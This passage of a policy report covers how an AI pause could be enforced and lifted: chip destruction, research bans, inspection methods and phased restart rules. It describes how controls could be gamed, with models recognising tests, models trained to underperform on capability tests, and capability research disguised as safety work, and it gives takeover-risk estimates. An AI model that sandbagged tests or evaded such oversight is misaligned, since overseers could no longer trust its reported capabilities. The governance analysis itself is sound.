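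Offering a high price would be most useful for getting people to hand over unregistered chips. Even at ten times the normal price, 150,000 of them would cost only about $47 billion. A smuggler or a struggling company might well sell, but a government with a secret AI project would not.

**Scheduled destruction.** Governments could also retire chips on a timetable, under the supervision that MIRI already requires for broken ones. To keep potential effective compute constant, they would have to destroy a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the remaining chips each year, where *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, governments would have to destroy two-thirds of the remaining chips annually and would have 0.4% of the original stock left after five years. If progress ran at half that pace, they would have to destroy about 42% a year and would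 have 6% left after five years.

The last option is to keep the chips but convert them to inference, using slow cables or add-on hardware to make training impractical. Customers would keep most of the computing power they use now, though very large models would run less well across slow connections. Owners would pay for the rewiring. Rodriguez and Cox mention "inference-only retrofit kits", but these still need development.

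| Option | Stock left after five years | Potential effective compute | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the chips and replace broken ones | 100% | 243 | Owners |
| Natural wear, 10% a year | 59% | 143 | Owners and customers |
| Buy-back of half the remaining chips each year | 3% | 8 | Taxpayers |
| Destruction of two-thirds each year | 0.4% | 1 | Owners or taxpayers, and customers |
| Conversion with slow cables | 100% | 243 if owners restore the fast cables | Owners |

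The main objection to destroying the chips is that it wastes useful machines. The same chip that could train a dangerous model can also help a hospital or a weather service. This is partly why MIRI decided against decommissioning the chips.

Destruction is also slow to undo. If governments found after two years that the danger had been exaggerated, they would have to wait at least nine months for factories to replace the original stock. Conversion has the opposite problem, since an owner who expelled the inspectors could put the fast cables back, perhaps within weeks.

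The two measures work better in sequence. Governments could convert the chips first, which would keep existing services running, and then destroy them as inference-only replacements arrived. They should start with the sites that companies used for frontier training, because those already have the fast connections and power supply that a breakout would need.

### Phones and home computers

Nobody could register every phone and laptop, so the scheme depends on these devices being bad at training. A phone is slow, has little memory and connects to other phones over a poor network. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run spread over many sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips.

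Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could conceivably commandeer that many, but not secretly. Plan A presents growth in device production as the greater concern. If factories looked likely to make about twice as many consumer devices as they do now, one group might be able to gather enough of them unnoticed. At current growth rates, this would happen in the mid-2030s.

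The plan offers two remedies for that case. Governments could cap production and let companies trade permits, which would work much like a tax on new devices. Manufacturers could instead redesign their chips so that they can't train AI, and sell as many of those as they liked. Governments could also combine the two by capping only the old designs. People would keep the devices they own, and nobody would need a licence to buy a new one.

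Plan A's trigger is based on the number of devices, but better algorithms matter at least as much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's frontier would fall from 5–10% to about 0.02–0.04% after five years. If the world had five billion phones and computers, that would be one or two million devices. At half that pace, it would be about 16 to 32 million.

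Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, so there may be more time than these figures suggest. Still, governments should base the trigger on how many devices a dangerous run would need, not just on how many the factories make. Redesigned chips would also take years to spread, because people would keep using their old phones and laptops. Manufacturers would therefore have to start the redesign well before consumer devices became a practical way to train a frontier model.

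## Limiting research that makes training cheaper

Even if governments stopped all chip production on the first day of the five-year halt, better algorithms would still leave a 243-fold jump. To shrink it, governments have to slow the research or control what people do with the results. They can do this in four ways, each of which lets something different accumulate.

| Measure | What it tries to stop | What still accumulates |
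|---|---|---|
| Limits on publication | New methods spreading from one group to others | Each group's private methods |
| Bans on certain research | Anyone finding new methods | Methods found in secret |
| A list of approved training methods | Anyone using new methods on monitored chips | Known methods that nobody may use yet |
| Compulsory openness | Secret leads | Methods that everyone knows, including cheaters |

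Publication limits could slow the field considerably, because researchers build on ideas that others publish. Google published the transformer, for example, and its competitors built their models on it. But a company could keep improving its own methods in private. An approved list does little by itself to reduce the overhang, since developers could start using everything they had discovered on the day the list ended. Only a research ban leaves people knowing less at the end of the pause than they otherwise would.

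### How much computing does a discovery take?

If new methods came only from very large experiments, limits on chips and training runs would slow research without further rules. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these models and their predecessors. For each one, he calculated the total FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

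Many of the totals are tiny. The last column shows how long one H100 would take to repeat the experiments at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
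| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model at a stable size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | Reduces the data a chip has to move | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. They are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers didn't need a full training run to check them. Some still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

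Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap set at the computation used to train GPT-2, and also about half under a cap set at the capacity of eight H100s. MIRI's agreement leaves sets of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so at least half of these discoveries could have been made on unmonitored hardware.

These figures may be too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers may have needed much more computing to show that an idea worked at scale. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas sooner. The computing used in these experiments has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is where MIRI's ban on training begins. But researchers may be using more chips only because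 they have more.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A small experiment can produce a new method without showing how valuable it is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. In small runs, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

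Much of the missing progress seems to depend on scale, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, as it did in the experiments that Epoch AI described. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage is about 350-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress over the period may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

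Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split in experiments with small models. Methods that help at any scale, used together, made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods known for helping large models made the smallest models worse, and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

If most progress works like this, a cap on large runs slows research because nobody can tell from small runs which ideas are worth keeping. A hidden project with a few chips would have the same problem. But untested ideas would still accumulate, and laboratories could try them at full scale after the pause. At first, MIRI's cap would not prevent laboratories from testing these ideas during the pause either, because it permits monitored runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, about 77 times the scale at which the transformer's estimated advantage was already 350-fold.

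The evidence for scale dependence is still fairly thin, since Gundlach and colleagues tested no transformer with more than 29 million weights and nothing invented after 2023, such as recent work on reasoning. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits could slow progress but not stop it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Meta model that performed no better took 31 million on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

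Loose limits on computing would probably slow algorithmic progress only a little. Tight limits might slow it a lot, but they would have to cover small computers, which few governments would want to police.

### What slower research would achieve

Suppose that research restrictions and training limits together slow algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grows 1.5 times a year instead of tripling. Over the five-year halt, algorithms would become 7.6 times as efficient instead of 243 times.

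| Potential effective compute after five years | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips unrestricted | 249,000 | 7,800 |
| Chip output frozen at the first day's rate | 1,900 | 60 |
| Chips frozen | 243 | 7.6 |

The slower rate also makes the other controls last longer. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower a 10²⁴ FLOP cap to only 1.3 × 10²³ by the end of the halt, instead of to 4.1 × 10²¹. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored H100s would need nearly eight months to reach the higher of these caps, rather than about a week to reach the lower one, and inspectors would have far less reason to worry about home computers.

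Holding progress to 1.5 times a year means slowing research to 37% of its old pace, so that five years bring about as much progress as 22 months did before. That may be achievable. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing. If the same is true of effort, a tenth of the effort would still improve algorithms by about 1.4 times a year.

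The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve now. If they improve 6-fold a year without restrictions, running research at 37% of its old pace still produces a 27-fold gain over five years. If they improve 10-fold a year, the gain is 70-fold.

### What MIRI would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict four kinds of research:

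- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of evading the training limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would ban some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal if it didn't make AI more generally capable. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would set these boundaries and answer researchers' questions about them.

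Countries would not be allowed to fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Each would also set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields, punish violations and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Someone who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models could then report it to the agency instead of posting it online.

Inspectors can also use the list of approved methods for monitored training runs to detect secret research, because somebody must have developed any unfamiliar method they find in a company's code.

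MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks a training cap cannot last indefinitely without such restrictions. It also worries that other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, might need far fewer chips than current approaches do.

Limits on this research could affect fairly few people. MIRI's draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many more could take up the research later, since millions have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

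Governments could also pay AI researchers to work on something else. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work by former Soviet nuclear scientists to make them less tempted to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of what five American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

### How would inspectors know?

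Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance and sorts them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He says which look strongest and where they fail, but he doesn't estimate how likely each is to catch a violation.

| Method | How much assurance it could give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Probably the best way to find secret projects, and available now | AI research needs few chips and leaves few physical traces |
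| Interviews with researchers | Useful alongside other evidence | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| Automated review of a company's code | Among the best ways to monitor known companies | Inspectors must know that the AI reviewer sees everything and can't be fooled |
| Checking training runs for new methods | Good for monitored chips | Misses secret data centres |
| Signed statements from several employees | Cheap but weak | A competent cheater could arrange them |
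| Testing models for unexplained improvement | A reason to investigate, not proof | Models may recognise tests, and nobody submits a secret model |
| Review of training data | Low for now, because the tools need more research | Officials may struggle to define a forbidden improvement |

Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But a hidden group would struggle to run larger experiments in secret and would want to use the big monitored data centres for them. Checking the methods used in those runs would deny the group most of the world's computing power.

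Rewards could make whistleblowing more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

Governments may hesitate to use the more aggressive powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, and the host country has no right to refuse, but nobody has ever used this power. Inspectors could probably become fairly confident that OpenAI or DeepSeek had stopped its research, but they would be much less confident about a secret government project whose staff believed they were serving their country.

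### Plan A would publish the research

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach by requiring companies to publish their methods. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants AI projects to stop hoarding their secrets. Under a supplement called the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would do their research in special data centres, and anyone could ask to see the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. Members of the public could also buy computing time there to run their own experiments.

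The models' weights would stay secret, because a stolen model would help covert projects and criminals. To protect them, the data centres would send out no more than about a megabyte a second, and a copy of everything they sent would be posted online. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take 12 days to send. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need more than three years.

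The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends openness mainly because its writers fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Officials have to decide which methods are too dangerous, and the best-informed experts currently work for the companies those officials would regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. Companies would also have less reason to develop neuralese, which makes AI reasoning unreadable, because competitors would copy it at once.

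A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR spent months questioning AI companies for a report on risk. It had to show in advance why each question mattered, lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted before publication. With open research, outsiders could look directly at what a company was doing. But the staff member also admits that the policy would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and give away a large part of America's lead over China.

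Openness would help covert projects too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three policies. The strictest would keep researchers inside a secure site and bar them from communicating with anyone outside. The middle one would let researchers come and go but publish only redacted reports. The table applies these guesses to the five-year halt. For example, if 67% of the progress leaks, a covert project gets about 3.4 years' worth of progress in five years.

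| Policy | Share of progress that leaks | Covert project's gain at 3 times a year | Covert project's gain at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 67% | 40 | 3.9 |
| Redacted reports | 47% | 13 | 2.6 |
| Researchers confined to the site | 14% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

If these guesses are right, slowing the research protects against leaks better than moderate secrecy does. A covert project would gain less from slower research published in full than from faster research published only in redacted reports. The plan's supporters agree, and say their main protection against leaks is to stop people from developing new algorithmic secrets.

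Critics reply that publication speeds up the research the plan is meant to slow, because it lets laboratories build on each other's work. People could also use published methods to improve models that anyone can already download. And a company that finds a new method may still profit from using it first.

Secrecy creates the opposite danger, that one project could gain a large lead without anyone else knowing. Suppose a hidden project's algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, while everyone else's become 1.5 times as efficient. After five years, the project's algorithms are 32 times as efficient as its rivals'. A company could build up such a lead legally if the rules limited only publication, but a ban on the research itself would make this illegal.

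Openness makes more sense for Plan A's years of slow development than for a complete halt. While companies are still training new models, outsiders need to know how they train them. During a halt there are no new frontier models to judge, so publishing a cheaper training method would mostly help people who plan to break the rules. Governments could still publish how companies are using their chips and what safety tests have found.

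### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about how to build or use atomic weapons, or produce the material for them, secret from the moment it exists. This "born secret" rule applies even to ideas that private citizens come up with. Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power plants, but the basic rule is still in force.

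The US rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created did not keep the bomb in one country. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies. The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

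Nuclear secrecy also had a physical barrier behind it. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, visible factories to produce. Someone who learns a cheaper way to train AI can try it on chips already on sale, and will need fewer of them if the method is better.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is closer to the AI case because officials have used it on mathematics and software. It lets the government forbid an inventor from publishing, selling or using an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography, and until 1996 American export rules also treated encryption as a weapon. Cryptographic ideas still became public. British government scientists kept their early-1970s discovery of public-key encryption secret, but American academics worked it out independently and published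 it in 1976.

Patent secrecy also works only on people who apply for patents. An AI researcher can instead post a discovery online the day they make it, or tell a friend at another company. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. When the nuclear rules began, the American government had organised most of the research itself, whereas private companies in several countries already know how to train frontier models. A secrecy law passed now could protect only what those companies have kept to themselves and what nobody has discovered yet.

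These precedents suggest that secrecy can delay progress by some years, mainly by discouraging people who want to obey the law. They give much less reason to expect that it would delay a determined government.

### Speech, safety research and public scrutiny

A ban on teaching and publishing raises a free-speech objection. Because the *Progressive* case was never resolved, nobody knows how American courts would treat such a ban. MIRI's draft suggests starting with publication and funding. Funding is the better place to start because refusing to pay for an experiment interferes less with liberty than forbidding people to discuss it. Withholding funding would also stop most expensive research, though not people working alone.

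As Scher warns, officials could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That may justify accepting some risk of abuse, but it doesn't prevent it. MIRI suggests protections such as narrow legal powers and control by more than one country, and independent courts would matter at least as much.

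Safety research is harder than medical research to separate from forbidden work. If researchers learn exactly how a model solves a problem, they may also learn how to train it more cheaply. Under Scher's scheme, laboratories could submit their plans for approval, perhaps with AI checking most of them quickly, but nobody can reliably predict what an experiment will lead to. A sensible default would be to allow safety research and review the results before publication, because banning everything that might improve efficiency would rule out much of the work a pause is meant to make time for.

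Pre-publication review would bring back the problem METR had with redactions, except that officials would choose what to remove. Outsiders would not know whether a regulator had hidden a dangerous method or an embarrassing result. Governments could reduce this problem by letting independent scientists see the full results and by publishing the reason for each refusal without describing the method.

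### When AI does the research

Limiting this research becomes harder once AI systems can do it themselves. Until then, a secret project needs both skilled people and chips, so inspectors can look for either. Afterwards it needs only chips and a good enough model, which it can copy as many times as the chips can run. It then has no staff who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It considers two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation could take months. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so progress could weaken both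 obstacles. In that case, a ban that held progress by human researchers to 1.5 times a year might not hold AI systems to that rate.

Governments could let chips run only models that are bad at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, that code make up no more than 5% of a new model's training data, and that the model be required to score below a set level on tests of research skill. However, a test score shows only that a model can do at least that well, so a model that scores low might still be good at research. Such rules also do nothing about capable models that already exist, which a government might steal if it could not download them.

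Inspectors could record everything an AI system wrote while doing research, which would raise far fewer legal or moral objections than doing the same to human researchers. But they could do this only on chips they knew about. Governments that want to limit research therefore have a strong reason to do it while the work still depends on a few thousand people.

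## Ending the pause in steps

Restrictions on chips and research are unlikely to be perfect, so some overhang will probably remain when a pause ends. Governments can keep it from causing a sudden jump by lifting the restrictions gradually.

A gradual release works only if the pause ends as planned, with inspectors still in the data centres and governments still able to refuse permission for a training run. If the agreement collapses, nobody enforces the steps, and developers can use everything that has accumulated. The pause should therefore keep the overhang from growing, even if there is a good plan for releasing it.

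### A 1,000-fold increase over four years

Suppose that when the pause ends, developers could train with 1,000 times as much effective compute as in the last frontier run before it. Governments let the permitted amount grow fivefold each year. Then

years to release = ln(stored increase) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the limit)

which comes to about 4.3 years.

| Years since the release began | Permitted effective compute | Jump if the agreement collapses now |
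|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.6 |

In the five-year example, effective compute would have grown 12-fold a year without a pause, so this release runs at about 65% of the ordinary pace. A country that breaks the agreement after two years reaches the same level as one that breaks it on the first day, but its jump is 40-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and safety researchers have had two years to work with the models in between.

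The release takes 4.3 years only if nothing more accumulates during it. If potential effective compute keeps growing by a factor of *h* each year, the gap between it and the limit shrinks by a factor of only 5 ÷ *h* a year.

| Yearly growth in potential during the release | Years until the limit catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 13.5 |
| 5 times or more | Never |

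So governments should keep the controls on chips and research in place when they start raising the training cap. If they lifted those controls at the same time, potential would again grow 12-fold a year, and the overhang would be larger after four years of raising the cap than at the start.

Governments could control the pace in several ways, which differ in how easily a developer could cheat.

| Method | What officials measure | Who would decide | Main way to game it |
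|---|---|---|---|
| A rising training cap | FLOP in each run | Governments, when they agree the rate | Improve models in ways that don't count as training |
| Chips released in batches | Computing power switched on | Inspectors who guard the idle chips | Seize the idle chips |
| A reserved share for customers | How each company divides its computing | Auditors inside the company | Disguise research as customer work |
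| Safety evidence | Test results and estimates of risk | An auditor or regulator | Put pressure on the assessors |
| A capability limit | Test scores | A government agency | Make a model score badly on purpose |

### Raising the cap and releasing chips

Governments could write the rate of a rising cap into the agreement, so that nobody has to negotiate each step. A fivefold annual increase could come as one step every January or as steps of about 14% a month. Small steps are easier to stop, but a regulator learns nothing from a step that ends before anyone has trained and tested a model under the new cap. Astra's training took four to six months, so six months seems close to the shortest useful interval between steps. Each step would then raise the cap by a factor of about 2.2.

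A training cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. If most of the stored increase is in chips, a developer could finish its permitted run quickly and spend the rest of the year on experiments, which would improve its algorithms and add to the overhang. Releasing chips in batches avoids this because it limits the computing power available for all work, including experiments. Inspectors would keep the remaining chips switched off, or connected only by slow cables, until their release date.

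Each batch has to be in proportion to the number of chips already running. If governments instead released a 1,000-fold increase in chips in five equal yearly batches, the first would multiply the number of working chips by about 200 and the last by only 1.25, so most of the jump would happen in the first year. With proportional batches, most of the stock stays idle until the last year or so.

Those idle chips are the method's weak point, because a government leaving the agreement would want a stockpile of them. Destroying chips, or not making them in the first place, removes the need to guard them.

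### Reserving computing power for customers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for slowing American labs. The simplest is a pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The project sees this as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume, so the other three options are in effect ways to end a pause:

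- Companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research.
- Companies use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months ago.
- Companies keep their risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a legal limit.

In the project's example, at least 70% of compute is reserved for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how the chips were used.

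A company could get around the customer share by having a friendly customer generate training data and then buying it back, so the project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. A company could also label its capability research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so the project would make companies publish the code and results of all their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got for free.

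Companies may keep their best code out of experiments that they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only when the rules seemed to work.

Fixed percentages have a more serious problem after a long pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, assumes that a lab normally spends half of its compute on capability research and that its compute quadruples each year. A lab that starts a year late can then follow its old path month by month with one eighth of its compute instead of half.

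If the lab's chips have grown 1,000-fold, it needs only 0.05% of them to match the computing it used for capability research before the pause. The 5% left over in AI Futures Project's example would give it 100 times that amount. To hold the pace down, governments would have to start the share at 0.05% and raise it fivefold a year, which would bring it back to half after the same 4.3 years. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.05% is 50 chips, and auditors would have to be sure that none of the other 99,950 were being used for capability research. An absolute limit on research computing would be a simpler rule to write, but auditors would find it no easier to check.

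### Permission that depends on safety evidence

A schedule based on dates does not depend on whether the next model is safe. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early proposal to make restarting conditional. Under this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops developing and deploying it and similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model passes a safety threshold.

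They suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. This seems sensible, because with a single threshold, small changes in a score could repeatedly stop and restart the work.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who decides that work can resume:

| Version | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | A developer can choose tests that its own model passes |
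| Contract between developers | The developers together | It may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, on the auditor's advice | Governments have to pass new laws or stretch old ones |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between effectiveness and feasibility. They note that with several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. The scheme stops only work related to the dangerous ability, and each pause might be short, so it would store up a much smaller jump than a five-year halt. Alaga and Schuett leave open what the thresholds should be.

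AI Futures Project proposes defining the threshold as a numerical risk limit. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep the result below a limit such as 1% a month.

The example comes from a calculation in which the project assumes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. By its estimate, regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight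 hours.

A monthly risk limit allows more total risk the longer the release lasts. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 4.3 years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 79%, higher than the 75% for racing at full speed. Real companies might stay well below the limit for much of that time. Even so, governments using this method over several years should set a total risk limit for the whole release and divide it up.

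The estimates also depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use a harsh estimate to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove the estimate was biased. In August the project thought a well-run version of this system would be ideal. By December it had changed its mind about what to do now, and Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favoured limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

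### What if safety research is slow?

A pause can last indefinitely if permission to proceed depends on evidence. Gan's paper examines when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline by which development must catch up. In his example, the final model without new safeguards would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12, so the lab has 30 months in all.

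The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, so the regulator would have to let the risk exceed the ceiling or the delay exceed the deadline.

Under Gan's preferred plan, the lab works only on safety at first, then follows the ordinary path of development. By then its compute has grown, so development needs a smaller share of it and the rest can stay on safety. If all the spare compute goes to safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, which is 13% of the value they would have received over the first five. This depends on safety research being productive enough. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety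 research removes, so Gan takes his figures from AI Futures Project's judgements.

The growth in compute that makes a restart dangerous is useful when the pause ends in steps, as long as the lab obeys the rules. If all the chips serve customers during the pause, as in AI Futures Project's simplest option, there may be little new safety evidence by the end.

### The proposals of 30 November

Two proposals published on 30 November 2026 would limit capability more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so he did not design the law as a way out of a pause. But governments that ended a pause would need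 rules to replace it, and they could use these.

Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and before releasing it. The government could block any of these steps if the danger to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland supports the idea but thinks the period is too short. He estimates that, even if it applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

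To control the overall pace, the law could limit the computing that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers the thresholds. A qualified agency would set them, and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes no values. The agency would therefore have to choose the values, which is the hardest decision, and would face the same arguments about evidence as any risk assessor.

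A few hours later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

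The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as human capabilities grow. "Human capabilities" needs a careful definition, because if officials counted what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise the limit for the next one.

In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". One missing detail is enforcement, since the proposal includes no authority to set the limits and no penalty for ignoring them.

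### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI does name a measure. It wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests, and calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

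The measure is useful to a regulator because it falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, so developers can roughly predict it before a run. Unlike an exam, it also doesn't run out of hard questions.

Comparing companies is harder because different labs calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged, according to UA.News. One likely reason is that labs divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their perplexities are e², or 7.4, and e^2.5, or 12.2. A regulator could fix this by measuring prediction per character and making every lab use the same text. The text would have to be new and secret, because a model that has seen a passage in training predicts it too well.

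A standard way to calculate perplexity would not solve the other problems. Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people, since even small language models beat people at guessing the next token. Officials would need other tests to decide what a given perplexity meant in practice.

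A capability limit would also reverse companies' usual incentive to report low perplexity. A company could submit an early version of a model or train the model to do badly on tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail. These checks require access inside the company, so a capability limit depends on auditors nearly as much as the other methods do.

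### How Plan A and MIRI's agreement would end

Plan A's end date for the pause is not binding, since the AIs doing alignment research might need longer. The scenario puts both the restart and superintelligence in 2040, so Plan A depends much more on the alignment work done before the restart than on a slow release afterwards. If that work had a hidden flaw, there would be little time to find it.

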